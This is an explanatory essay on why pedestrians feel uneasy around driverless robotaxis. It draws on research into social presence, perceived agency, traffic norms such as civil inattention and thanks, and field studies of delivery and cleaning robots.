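# Why pedestrians find driverless cars unsettling: social presence, norms and the evidence

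## Crossing the road when nobody is driving

Several companies now run driverless cars as taxis on public streets, with no human in the driving seat, and pedestrians there have to cross in front of them. Some people feel uneasy doing so even when the car slows in good time and waits until they have passed. Researchers have several conflicting explanations for this unease. The disagreement matters for design, because a manufacturer that thinks pedestrians miss the driver's nod will build a different car from one that thinks they dislike the way the car brakes.

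Researchers mostly use the term "autonomous vehicles", which also covers cars with a person on board to supervise. Whether someone is on board makes a large difference to pedestrians, because a supervisor in the front seat looks much like a driver, and a pedestrian may never learn that the car was driving itself.

### One crossing, twice

A woman stands at the kerb of a two-lane street about seven metres wide, with no traffic lights. Traffic researchers would call a crossing here unsignalised, meaning that pedestrian and vehicle must settle between them who goes first. A car in the far lane is fifty metres away and doing 40 km/h, so it will reach her crossing point in about four and a half seconds. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018), a survey of research on how people cross roads, cites a mean walking speed of 1.49 metres per second on zebra crossings.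 At that pace she needs 4.7 seconds to cross, so if she sets off now and the car keeps its speed, she will still be in its path when it arrives.

When a human is driving, the crossing usually goes smoothly. The pedestrian first judges the gap, which people do fairly well in town (they can estimate a car's speed correctly up to about 45 km/h, according to the same survey). Then she looks at the driver through the windscreen. If the driver looks back, she knows that the driver has seen her. Eye contact may also put some pressure on the driver, since some of the studies that Rasouli and Tsotsos reviewed found drivers more likely to slow down and yield after it. She sees the car slow down. The driver may nod or lift a few fingers from the wheel, but often does neither. She steps out, perhaps glances at the driver again halfway, and raises a hand in thanks near the far kerb. The driver may raise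 one back.

If the same car has no driver, the approach hardly changes. The pedestrian judges the gap in the same way, though she may recognise the car by the sensors on its roof and hang back a little. The look changes completely, because she sees only an empty seat and a steering wheel through the windscreen. The car's sensors may have detected her well before a driver would have, but she can't tell, and her look no longer puts pressure on anybody.

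The car still slows, but the pedestrian now has to judge almost entirely from its speed whether it will let her cross. When a human driver brakes late, she can at least see whether the driver has looked up. There is also no driver to gesture to her, though the manufacturer may have fitted an external display instead. Such a display uses lights, text, symbols, eyes or a face on the outside of the car to show people what the car has detected or is about to do. Crossing takes the same 4.7 seconds, but when she glances at the car halfway across, she again sees an empty seat. She may still wave in thanks, even though there is no driver to see it.

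Rasouli and Tsotsos call the result of removing the driver a "social interaction void". Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether it really is a void. People do not always treat machines as just machines. If the woman felt that she was dealing only with a machine, as people do with a lift door, she would have no reason to miss the nod or wonder about the wave. Social presence is the sense that one is dealing with another social being, whether or not one is. Perceived agency is the weaker impression that something perceives, intends and decides, whether or not it does. People can see agency in a wasp, for example, without feeling that they are dealing with a social being. A pedestrian who wonders whether the car has "seen" her is granting it some agency. If she feels snubbed when it pulls away, she is also treating it as a social presence.

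A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, and people who break it meet disapproval or are asked to explain themselves. Norms can differ widely from laws, and Rasouli and Tsotsos give the example of a street where most drivers exceed the speed limit. They also retell the case of a 34-year-old woman who was extremely cautious, and often hesitant, at stop and yield signs. She had four accidents in four years and was legally at fault in none of them. In three of the four, another driver hit her from behind, and one of those drivers was in a police car. A driverless car that strictly obeys the law could likewise conflict with what everyone around it expects.

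### Where pedestrians meet driverless cars in late 2026

How often any of this happens depends heavily on where one lives. Most of the driverless cars that pedestrians now meet are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers on public roads. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put its fleet at 4,000 cars in October and reported that it planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the end of the same month, Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with a Waymo service and another 15 due to follow. Waymo's competitors in the United States are smaller. Amazon's Zoox was still expanding its pilot areas in Las Vegas in the spring, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

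The other big fleets are Chinese. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It serves more than 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou alone and also runs cars in Shenzhen and Shanghai. In September it began a driverless trial with invited passengers in Zagreb. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries and more than 60 cities at the end of July, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网. Baidu's robotaxi arm, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), which draws on Baidu's quarterly results.

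Counts of cities probably overstate the number of places where a pedestrian will meet a car with nobody in the driving seat. Apollo Go carries passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai, but in London it is still testing. Waymo's fleet also varies widely between cities. Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from early September: more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region, more than 900 in Los Angeles, just over 50 in Houston and a few dozen in Denver. Given the area each service covers, there are roughly three cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles, 1.4 in San Francisco and less than half a car in Houston. These figures are rough, but they suggest that pedestrians studied in Los Angeles would have had much more practice with driverless cars than those studied in Houston.

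A pedestrian in California will often face a Waymo car with nobody in it. Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, but 47.9% of the miles its cars drove there in the third quarter had no rider aboard, according to state data analysed by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At other times, a passenger in the back may look at the pedestrian but has no say in whether the car stops. Usually, no remote driver is steering the car either. Waymo's staff do help cars from a distance, but the data show about 4.9 stops for such help per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles.

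Cities have had to tell residents how to behave around cars with no driver. The City of San Antonio, for example, published a page of advice, *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026), in March, when Waymo's service was arriving. (Since October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) has invited anyone in the city to hail a ride.) The city's page opens by asking how people should interact with these cars when there is "no driver behind the wheel to make eye contact". It tells pedestrians that the cars can detect people at the kerb, in crosswalks or entering a street, and that a marked crosswalk is still the safest place to cross. It also reminds them that "it's a computer" and warns them not to approach or touch the vehicle, because it may suddenly start moving again.

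This is sensible advice, but it doesn't replace the look. Pedestrians learn from it that the cars detect people in general, but they still can't tell whether this car has detected them. The city evidently included the reminder about the computer because it thought some residents might treat the car as something else.

### Four reactions that studies often mix

A pedestrian who disliked crossing in front of a robotaxi may well say that it felt uncomfortable. That word can cover at least four reactions, with different causes and remedies.

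The simplest kind of unease is the fear of being hit. It depends on speed and distance, and people also feel it in front of human drivers. A pedestrian can be afraid of a speeding lorry precisely because they are sure what it will do.

Pedestrians can be unsure what a car will do even when there is hardly any danger. When a car creeps towards a junction at walking pace, a pedestrian may not fear injury but still not know whether to cross. This uncertainty should end as soon as the car makes its next move clear, for example by stopping completely.

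Distrust is more of a settled judgement, and it can be about the technology or the company behind it. People can distrust driverless cars even when none are around. They can also remain distrustful after a car has stopped and let them cross safely, because they may doubt that the next one will stop.

The fourth reaction is a feeling of eeriness or affront. A pedestrian may be sure that a car stopped five metres away will stay there, and have no quarrel with the company, but still get a chill from the empty seat or feel that something has ignored her. None of the other three reactions covers this. Eeriness and affront are probably separate feelings, but making the car safer would not obviously remove either.

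Studies mix these four reactions because the usual measures don't separate them. A questionnaire about how comfortable people would feel crossing in front of an autonomous vehicle combines all four in a single number. A pedestrian who waits an extra second at the kerb may be frightened, unsure, suspicious or just curious, and would look the same on video. In their review of methods, Rasouli and Tsotsos note that critics of questionnaires doubt how honestly people answer and how well they remember a particular moment in traffic, and that recordings often leave the motive for an action unclear. They favour filming people first and then going up to them to ask. That helps, although a person who felt all four reactions at once may not be able to say which of them held her back.

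### Four explanations and one tangle

The main explanations for the unease roughly match these reactions. The social explanation is that pedestrians sense the car as a social presence and are put out when it breaks the norms such a presence should follow. The uncanny explanation is that the car is creepy because it seems to fall between a thing and a being, or because people cannot tell whether it is a threat. A third group of researchers thinks pedestrians simply miss the driver's signals, such as a glance or a nod, that helped them predict what would happen next. Others blame the way the car moves, because it may brake, creep or hesitate in ways people do not expect from a human driver.

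These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if a light on the bonnet reliably showed when the car was going to stop, and everyone in town had learned to read it. If people are uneasy only because signals are missing, the unease should more or less vanish. Some of it should remain if they are uneasy because the car fails as a social presence, since people can learn from a light what the car will do without being acknowledged.

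These explanations are very hard to test on a real street, because the suspected causes occur together. The first Waymos in San Antonio were new to the city, drove in their own manner and had nobody at the wheel. They also looked odd enough that the city's own page mentioned a "futuristic Ghostbusters movie". If a passer-by froze at the kerb, any of these four features would explain it. Waiting for the novelty to wear off does not separate them, because people who get used to how the cars look are also learning how they move.

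Researchers have tried to separate the causes with Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden human operates a machine that participants believe works by itself. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe two ways of doing this with a car. In one, used in the well-known Ghost Driver experiments, the experimenter drives while disguised as a car seat, so pedestrians see an ordinary car with nobody in it. In the other, the experimenter steers from a concealed wheel on the right-hand side while a dummy driver sits in the usual place. The set-ups isolate different factors, because the costume removes any visible person while the dummy driver removes only the impression that the person in view is driving.

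Either way, the car can be an ordinary model, so an odd appearance doesn't affect the comparison. A human is really driving, so the car also moves like any other human-driven car. This helps researchers study the effect of the absent driver alone, but it makes the method a poor test of whether machine driving is what bothers people. Novelty is harder to remove. Someone who sees a robotaxi with an empty front seat may know what it is, whereas an apparently empty saloon car approaching a crossing is, if anything, stranger.

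## How a driverless car comes to be felt as a social presence

The social explanation only works if pedestrians sense, at some level, that somebody is in the car, even though they can see through the windscreen that nobody is. Psychologists have known for about eighty years that people readily see minds in things much simpler than a car.

### Triangles that fight

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students simply to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely as geometry, and even that student called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 saw the shapes as living things, mostly people (two students saw birds), and 19 of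 them told a connected story, typically about two men and a girl.

The shapes had no faces, so the impression must have come from how they moved. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, reviewed the later research on which movements have this effect. Things tend to look alive when they set off by themselves, suddenly change speed or direction, head for a goal, or react to something at a distance. For example, if one square approaches another and the second rushes off before the first touches it, viewers report that the second ran away. These impressions persist even in adults who know they are looking at shapes. *When shapes are more than shapes*, another review, describes animations of only 13 to 23 seconds that convey quite rich social plots.

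A car meets nearly all of these conditions. It pulls away under its own power, speeds up, steers around things and brakes for a pedestrian who is still metres away. But an ordinary car does all this too, so motion alone can't explain why a driverless one should feel different. Presumably pedestrians normally attribute the purpose they see in the movement to the driver. Without a driver, the movement looks just as purposeful, but they can attribute that purpose only to the car. This is an inference, because the triangles had no drivers and so can't show what happens when one is removed.

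### What sort of someone

People may also treat a machine as an agent because that is the easiest way to predict what it will do. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways of making such predictions. The physical stance means applying the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance means assuming that a thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. People do this with each other all the time, and also with chess computers.

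A pedestrian can't inspect a robotaxi's software and doesn't know what its engineers intended for her exact situation, so the easiest prediction she can make is "It has seen me, so it will wait." Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs to it really does have beliefs, but she can predict the car's behaviour this way without agreeing with him.

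The intentional stance accounts only for perceived agency. Dennett applies it even to thermostats, which don't make people feel snubbed. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2007 that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency and experience, when they compare characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Agency covers capacities such as planning and self-control, while experience covers the capacity to feel things like pain or fear. People rated the robot as having some agency but hardly any experience. If they see a driverless car similarly, they may hold it responsible for what it does without worrying about its feelings. That would explain why people feel snubbed by the car better than it would explain why they thank it. This explanation also doesn't require the car to look human, unlike the uncanny valley, which is the dip in people's liking for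 figures that look almost human.

Communication researchers are more interested in what it is like to be with such a thing. Frank Biocca defined social presence as the feeling of "being with another". *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), an experiment with virtual humans, still uses this definition and notes that people who feel more social presence react more as they would face to face. Kwan Min Lee defined presence more generally as "a psychological state in which the virtuality of experience is unnoticed", as quoted in *Protean Kinematics*. Lee's definition suits a driverless car badly because the car is real, and the pedestrian would have to overlook the empty driving seat, which is probably the first thing she notices. Biocca's definition works better because people can feel they have company even when they know they don't.

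Questionnaires can easily mix up social presence with the realism of a simulation. *Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator* (2022), a virtual reality study, uses a scale for the presence of the autonomous vehicle. One item is whether "the vehicle was aware of your presence", but others are whether its sound helped people locate it and whether it felt real, so a high total could just mean that the simulation was good.

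### Lift doors and driverless trains

Few people seem to feel that a lift door or a driverless train is someone, although both also act by themselves. A lift door even responds to people, reopening when somebody sticks an arm in the gap. A driverless train speeds up and brakes without anyone at the controls, and on some lines passengers can sit at the front, where the driver would have been. Heider and Simmel's film also had a door in it. All 33 students who saw living things in the film described the shapes as moving the door, and none described the door as moving the shapes.

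Self-movement, responsiveness and a missing driver therefore don't seem to be enough, at least not separately. The lift and the train don't appear to make any choice about the person in front of them. The lift door follows such a simple rule that people can predict it entirely from the design stance, and a train doesn't negotiate with people on the platform. At an unsignalised crossing, by contrast, the car may go first or let the pedestrian go first, depending partly on what she does. While she tries to guess its next move, it also seems to be guessing hers.

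This apparent choice is the best candidate explanation for the difference, though the case for it rests on theory and everyday experience rather than on an experiment comparing the three machines. Researchers could test it by checking whether a robotaxi seems less like a person where a traffic light determines who goes first than at a crossing without a light, as this explanation predicts.

### What people say about the cars

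Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people in Sweden pictures of a car in eight situations, each with a short description. In half of the situations, the car gave way to a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. One group saw a driver at the wheel and the other saw an empty seat. On a seven-point scale, the two groups rated the car's behaviour as about equally intentional (4.32 with a driver, 4.42 without). They rated bad behaviour as more intentional when there was no driver (3.71 against 2.97). If people excused a machine because it can't help itself, one would expect the opposite. People in the driverless group also agreed with each other less in their ratings. The study was small, though, and four of the 23 people in that group said they hadn't noticed that the car was driverless.

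In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to watch short traffic scenes and explain in their own words why a particular vehicle did what it did. These participants were just as likely to mention mental states for an autonomous vehicle as for a human driver. Another 382 people rated the explanations, and they gave higher ratings to those that gave the vehicle a purpose than to those about how things could have gone differently. The researchers asked for several kinds of explanation, including ones based on purpose, so the results don't show how often people would talk about vehicles this way unprompted.

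Unlike participants in these two studies, those in *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) crossed in front of a car, using a headset, and they described it in social terms. One participant trusted the car because it "immediately braked when it saw me". When the researchers made the car move unexpectedly, several people said that it was "playing a game" and one called it a "psychopath". In *On face value*, a field study on real roads by Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), some pedestrians gave hand signals to a car with a hidden driver.

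### Habit or belief

A pedestrian who says a driverless car "saw me" may only mean that its sensors detected them, just as people say a printer "doesn't want to print" without meaning it literally. So it matters whether pedestrians treat the car as someone out of habit or because they believe, on reflection, that it has something like a mind.

The best-known case for habit comes from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. According to CSLI Publications' page for their book, *The Media Equation*, it reports that people are polite to computers and that a large face on a screen can intrude on their personal space. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". On this view, someone who waves at an empty driving seat is acting much like someone who apologises to a chair after bumping into it, and may not feel that anyone is there.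 *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, a study of AI health advice, treats social presence as a feeling that social cues may produce, separate from the application of social rules.

A habitual response should be quick, and people should disown it when asked, whereas they should stand by a belief and act on it. For example, a pedestrian who believed that a robotaxi could feel embarrassed might step out in front of it to shame it into stopping. By this test, the waves and the "psychopath" remark could easily be habit. The ratings in Sweden are closer to belief because people had time to think about them, but they concern only agency, and nobody there said that the car had feelings or that they felt they were with someone.

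Even the habit may not last. In the original politeness experiment, published in 1994, a computer gave people a lesson and then praised its own teaching. People rated it more kindly when they answered on that same computer (5.6 out of 9) than on an identical one in the next room (4.5), as though to spare its feelings. There were only ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and got 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new. (Another possibility is that they now assume all computers are connected, and were being polite to both.)

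If robotaxis seem like a social presence only because they are new, that impression should fade as people get used to them, and pedestrians in San Francisco should already wave at them less than pedestrians in cities where the service has just started. But pedestrians have to work out who goes first with a robotaxi, which they never have to do with a desktop computer. If they are responding to the choice the car seems to make about them, the response could well outlast the novelty.

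### The shuttle in Sion

All these theories treat agency as something the pedestrian attributes to the car. Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) disagree with this approach in *Stopping Aside*. They study how people make their actions recognisable to each other, and avoid explaining behaviour by hidden thoughts or intentions. In their view, agency arises from the whole situation, including the street, the vehicle and the people in and around it, rather than belonging to the machine.

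Their evidence is eight hours of video from a self-driving shuttle that ran through the old centre of Sion, Switzerland, in 2016 and 2017. It travelled at no more than 20 km/h and always had a trained operator on board. One street on its route was 2.40 metres wide and the shuttle was 2.11 metres wide, so nobody could squeeze past. The researchers found 35 cases in which pedestrians stopped, stepped aside and turned to watch the shuttle go by, and analysed 18 of them closely. In one, a family of six lined up along a wall within seconds, and the passengers laughed as one of the boys flattened himself against it with his arms stretched out.

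These encounters often ended with a gesture of gratitude. In the cases the researchers describe, it was the operator who nodded or waved to the pedestrians. Once, a man put his back to the wall to let the shuttle pass, but the shuttle stopped because its software made it stop for any unexpected obstacle. The operator nodded and the man walked on. The nod may have been a thank-you or a signal to go ahead. It is hard to say whether the software or the operator gave way to him. Mlynář and colleagues would say the question is badly put, because what each did made sense only together with what the other did.

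The strongest objection to the social explanation is that pedestrians who wave at a robotaxi or make way for it may just be doing what people usually do in traffic. They could behave this politely without seeing a mind in the machine, just as people step aside for a wheelbarrow. The researchers themselves say it isn't certain that the automation mattered to the pedestrians at all. Such politeness is therefore poor evidence of social presence.

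The objection doesn't show that pedestrians feel nothing, since Mlynář and colleagues chose not to study feelings. Their shuttle also had someone on board to nod to pedestrians, which a robotaxi lacks, and they ask who will thank pedestrians when there is no driver. That question gives the social explanation some support, because if people normally get thanked for making way, a pedestrian could feel slighted when no thanks come, even if she sees no mind in the car.

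### The story developers tell

The word "autonomous" may encourage people to see the car as a person. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on interviews with about 50 developers, researchers and others between 2019 and 2021. It describes a "narrative of autonomy", in which a self-sufficient machine takes over from an error-prone human. Waymo, for example, said it was building "the world's most experienced driver". In the interviews, however, developers admitted how much the cars depended on maps, road markings and other people's work. Insiders joked that you could recognise a driverless car by the two people in the front, and one developer mentioned a team of 100 in India who labelled sensor data for maps.

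The joke is dated now that robotaxis run with nobody in the front, but people still write the software, label the data and occasionally help the cars remotely. So a pedestrian who thinks the car has decided to let her cross is crediting it with a lot of human work.

That makes her wrong about where the decision came from, as Heider and Simmel's students were wrong about the triangles, but it doesn't weaken her impression. By Tennant and Stilgoe's argument, the impression may come partly from advertising. If so, it should weaken in people who learn how much human help the cars need. Some pedestrians may also be thinking of the company rather than the car. If a robotaxi ignores them, they may be annoyed with Waymo, which employs people who could have made the car more polite.

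## The norms a driverless car may violate

People sense a driver in every ordinary car and rarely mind, so the feeling that someone is there can't by itself make a driverless car unsettling. The social explanation needs another part, which is that the car seems to treat pedestrians badly. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Pedestrians sense a driverless car as a social presence.
2. They expect a social presence to keep the norms that people keep with each other.
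3. A car with nobody in the driving seat can't keep some of those norms, however well it drives.
4. Pedestrians feel the breach as unease, even when the crossing is safe.

A pedestrian may sense a presence in the car without expecting manners from it, but there are hints that some people do expect them. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, some participants attributed a car's unexpected acceleration to "a failure of attention". This is close to a reproach, because road users owe each other attention.

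It is easy to overstate the claim that a driverless car can't follow the norms, because a manufacturer could easily make one flash its lights in thanks. The argument holds only if such a flash wouldn't count as thanks, or at least if cars don't do it yet.

The claim about unease is the hardest to establish. A pedestrian whom the car ignores may be uncertain or afraid only because she is less sure that it will stop, not because it has broken a norm. Evidence that the breach itself causes unease would have to show that she still feels it when she is sure the car will stop. Opinion polls offer only weak support for the idea that people can feel uncomfortable about the cars without doubting their safety. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars but tend to believe that these cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about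 self-driving cars?* Someone who expects the cars to be safe one day may still think them dangerous now, and the finding isn't about crossing the road.

Carmakers have taken seriously the idea that driving among other people is a social activity for at least a decade. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) describes how Nissan hired social scientists for this reason. They found road users' behaviour hard to turn into an algorithm because it depends heavily on the situation.

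### Garfinkel's lodgers

People rarely notice this sort of norm until somebody breaks it, so asking them about it reveals little. In the 1960s the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students break norms on purpose. He told them to behave like lodgers in their own family's house for up to an hour, being polite and formal and speaking only when spoken to. Most families were bewildered, and many were angry. One student asked his mother whether she minded if he had a snack, and she wanted to know what had got into him. Other families decided that the student must be ill or overworked.

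In a breaching experiment like this, people's reactions show the researcher that they had an expectation, and their attempts to repair the situation show what it was. The families hadn't known that they had a rule against excessive politeness. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* reports a similar finding from experiments at a zebra crossing and in a parking lot, where several pedestrians who met an automated vehicle said they hadn't realised before how much they relied on communicating with drivers.

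Surprise alone doesn't prove that a norm exists. If a lift door opened upwards, people would be startled, but nobody would feel wronged. The families asked for reasons and invented excuses, which is the kind of reaction to look for in pedestrians. Garfinkel didn't regard his demonstrations as experiments in the strict sense. They had no control group, so they can reveal a norm but can't show how much of anyone's unease comes from the violation.

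Some people now run rough breaching experiments on the cars. In *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, Herger (2026) complains about people who jump in front of robotaxis to test them, and recalls that the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise had a series of videos of this. The people who do this would presumably hesitate to try it on a human driver, who might be frightened or furious.

### Noticing people, then leaving them alone

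The sociologist Erving Goffman coined the term civil inattention for the way strangers briefly acknowledge each other and then look away. In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), he describes two people approaching each other on a pavement. They look at each other until they are about eight feet apart and then lower their eyes as they pass, in "a kind of dimming of lights". Each person glances to show that they have noticed the other, then looks away to show that they want nothing from them. People can break the norm by staring at someone or by looking through them as if they were furniture.

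A driver who has stopped at a zebra crossing typically looks at the pedestrian, then looks ahead again while she crosses. A driverless car can't give her that glance. Pedestrians in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* commonly said they missed getting an acknowledgement that they had been noticed.

But a driver's glance also gives pedestrians useful information, so they might miss it in a driverless car for that reason alone. To test whether manners matter too, researchers need a car that seems to pay pedestrians too much attention. The extra attention should put people off if they expect civil inattention, but not if they only want information.

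*Would You Trust Driverless Service?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a Korean experiment in which 45 students aged 18 to 34 (16 men and 29 women) viewed eight scenes through a virtual reality headset. In four scenes, a small red delivery vehicle called Deliboy, with a cap and bow tie, drove up to the participant, who was waiting for a friend. It said it was looking for whoever had ordered a pizza and asked, "What were you up to?" In the other four, a driverless shuttle called Dovy pulled in near a bus stop and asked which bus the participant was waiting for. The researchers varied whether the vehicle stopped 1 metre or 3.5 metres away, and whether it made eye contact by blinking and moving its eyes. After each scene, participants rated on seven-point scales how close they felt to the vehicle, how much they trusted it and how much they liked the brand.

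Distance on its own made no significant difference to any of the ratings. Moving eyes on their own made people feel closer to the vehicle but didn't significantly change trust or liking. However, the effect of moving eyes on all three ratings depended on distance. With Deliboy, moving eyes raised every rating when the vehicle kept its distance and lowered them all when it came close. Trust in the shuttle and liking for its brand followed the same pattern. People who felt closer to a vehicle also trusted it somewhat more (a path coefficient of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship) and liked its brand more.

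In interviews, several participants stressed that they were just passing by or had nothing to do with the vehicle. When it approached and tried to start a conversation, they felt it had crossed a boundary. Most tended to avoid a relationship with it, and some reported pressure or a sense of threat. Deliboy bothered them more than the shuttle did, partly because it left the pavement and crossed the lawn towards them, whereas a bus is supposed to stop in front of people.

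This fits civil inattention better than it fits a simple wish for information, but it isn't decisive. In the Deliboy scenes with moving eyes, the whole vehicle also turned to face the participant, and people may dislike a machine moving about a metre away. That can't fully explain the result, because the shuttle moved only its eyes. The vehicles spoke in every scene, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of being spoken to. No participant had to cross in front of a vehicle, and Choi and colleagues didn't ask whether the vehicle had been rude or broken a norm. They also had no human-driven vehicle for comparison, and a delivery driver who leaned out a metre away, stared and asked what you were doing would be unsettling too.

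Civil inattention predicts that pedestrians at a crossing should be more comfortable with a light that comes on briefly when the car detects them than with one that tracks them all the way across, even though the tracking light gives them more information. This prediction could easily fail. If pedestrians preferred the tracking light, the norm would be a poor guide to what they want.

### Watching without being watchable

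The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1908 that people can't look at each other without also revealing something about themselves. Someone who looks at a stranger reveals where they are looking and usually something about why. A robotaxi, which has cameras on all sides, is an exception because a person standing next to it at a red light can't tell what the cameras are pointed at, whether they are recording or who will see the pictures.

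On this account, a pedestrian should feel uneasy walking past a parked robotaxi with its sensors running, even if she doesn't intend to cross in front of it. She should also feel better if somebody covers the cameras. If people are relaxed beside parked robotaxis, this norm can't explain much of their unease at crossings. That result seems quite possible, because city dwellers walk past security cameras all day without much visible discomfort, although security cameras differ from robotaxis in that they don't drive towards people.

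A little evidence comes from people who imagined having a vehicle behind them, where it could detect them but they couldn't see it. For *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart with a top speed of 9.5 mph in a shopping mall or airport. They assigned 57 to imagine being a pedestrian and 59 to imagine riding in the cart. Participants looked at sketches of nine situations, such as overtaking or turning, and either rated how safe they would feel if the cart behaved in various ways or chose the behaviour they preferred.

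People said a driverless cart would concern them most if it approached from behind, rather than from the front or the side. One sketch showed the cart stuck behind a pedestrian with no room to pass. Most people who imagined being the pedestrian said they would get out of its way. Seven explained that they would be uncomfortable or anxious with the cart following them, and six mentioned the risk of being hit. However, people would probably dislike having any vehicle behind them, whoever was driving it, and Golchoubian and colleagues say a comparison with a human-driven cart is still needed.

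### Giving and receiving thanks

The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed in 1960 that nearly all societies have a norm of reciprocity, under which people should help those who have helped them. Thanking someone is the smallest way to return a favor, and in traffic it is often the only way. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024), which reviews field observations of people and vehicles, notes that pedestrians nod and gesture to thank drivers and to make their intentions clear.

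A pedestrian who waits at the kerb to let a robotaxi turn gets no thanks for the favour. When the robotaxi waits for her, she can wave, and the car gives no sign of having seen it, but she isn't owed any thanks. If missing thanks are part of what unsettles pedestrians, they should feel worse after giving way to a robotaxi than after one has given way to them, even if both encounters were equally safe.

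Manufacturers could also test this cheaply by having the car flash its lights in thanks after a pedestrian lets it go first. By then the encounter is over, so the flash can't help her predict what the car will do. If it still improves her opinion of the encounter, she wanted more than information. But people may find automatic thanks hollow, as they might a recorded message that their call is important.

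### Adjusting to each other

Goffman also wrote that pedestrians avoid collisions by each shifting a little, seeing the other shift and correcting again, usually without thinking about it. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes between responding to social cues, for example by yielding to pedestrians, and behaving contingently, which means basing responses on the consequences of what has just happened. A car that always brakes for people does only the first, and it doesn't negotiate with them over who gives way.

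The best evidence about what happens when a machine doesn't adjust comes from robots on pavements. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed Starship's knee-high delivery robots through the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton. They filmed about 12 hours over three days and checked their observations during a week in Tallinn. Two of the researchers ordered deliveries and shadowed the robots from the shop to the drop-off. They then analysed the recordings moment by moment, looking at what people did rather than asking how they felt.

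People constantly made small changes to let the robots through. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp-post. Another turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. Within ten seconds, a restaurant worker taking in a delivery pulled his trolley aside, pulled it in further as the robot hesitated, and waited for the robot to leave before placing a traffic cone. Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work". They argue that a robot travels smoothly partly because of the work of people around it, whom its designers don't think of as users.

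The robots did little in return. One braked so abruptly on some floor markings that the person behind almost fell over it. No obstacle was in sight, so nobody could have predicted the stop.

Pelikan and colleagues warn that people who accommodate a robot don't necessarily accept it. The warning is fair, and a company can't count the absence of trouble as approval. But accommodation doesn't show that people resented the robots either, and most people hardly noticed them. If one-sided adjustment reliably caused unease, 12 hours of video would probably show more of it than a few people pulling an antenna or hurrying a robot along. However, a 35-kilogram robot may be too small to unsettle anyone.

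In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) found more friction with larger machines. They filmed six hours of two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in a big European airport during normal working hours. From this footage they chose 40 episodes for close study and transcribed 22 shorter clips.

In one clip, a couple and a mother with a child are walking across a hall when a robot stops right in front of them. They stop too, because it isn't clear whether the robot is giving way. After a few seconds they start to walk round it, just as it sets off again into the path of the mother and child. The mother has to pull the child along almost at a run to get past. In another clip, a robot heads into a queue at a café. The customers make a gap for it, but it wiggles from side to side without going through. A woman widens the gap, and the robot turns and goes round the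 other way, so somebody else has to move.

Brown and colleagues describe the robots as "breaching devices" because their failures reveal what people do for each other without noticing. Between two people, stepping aside also signals that the other should adjust in turn, but when the mother stepped aside, the robot in the hall did the opposite.

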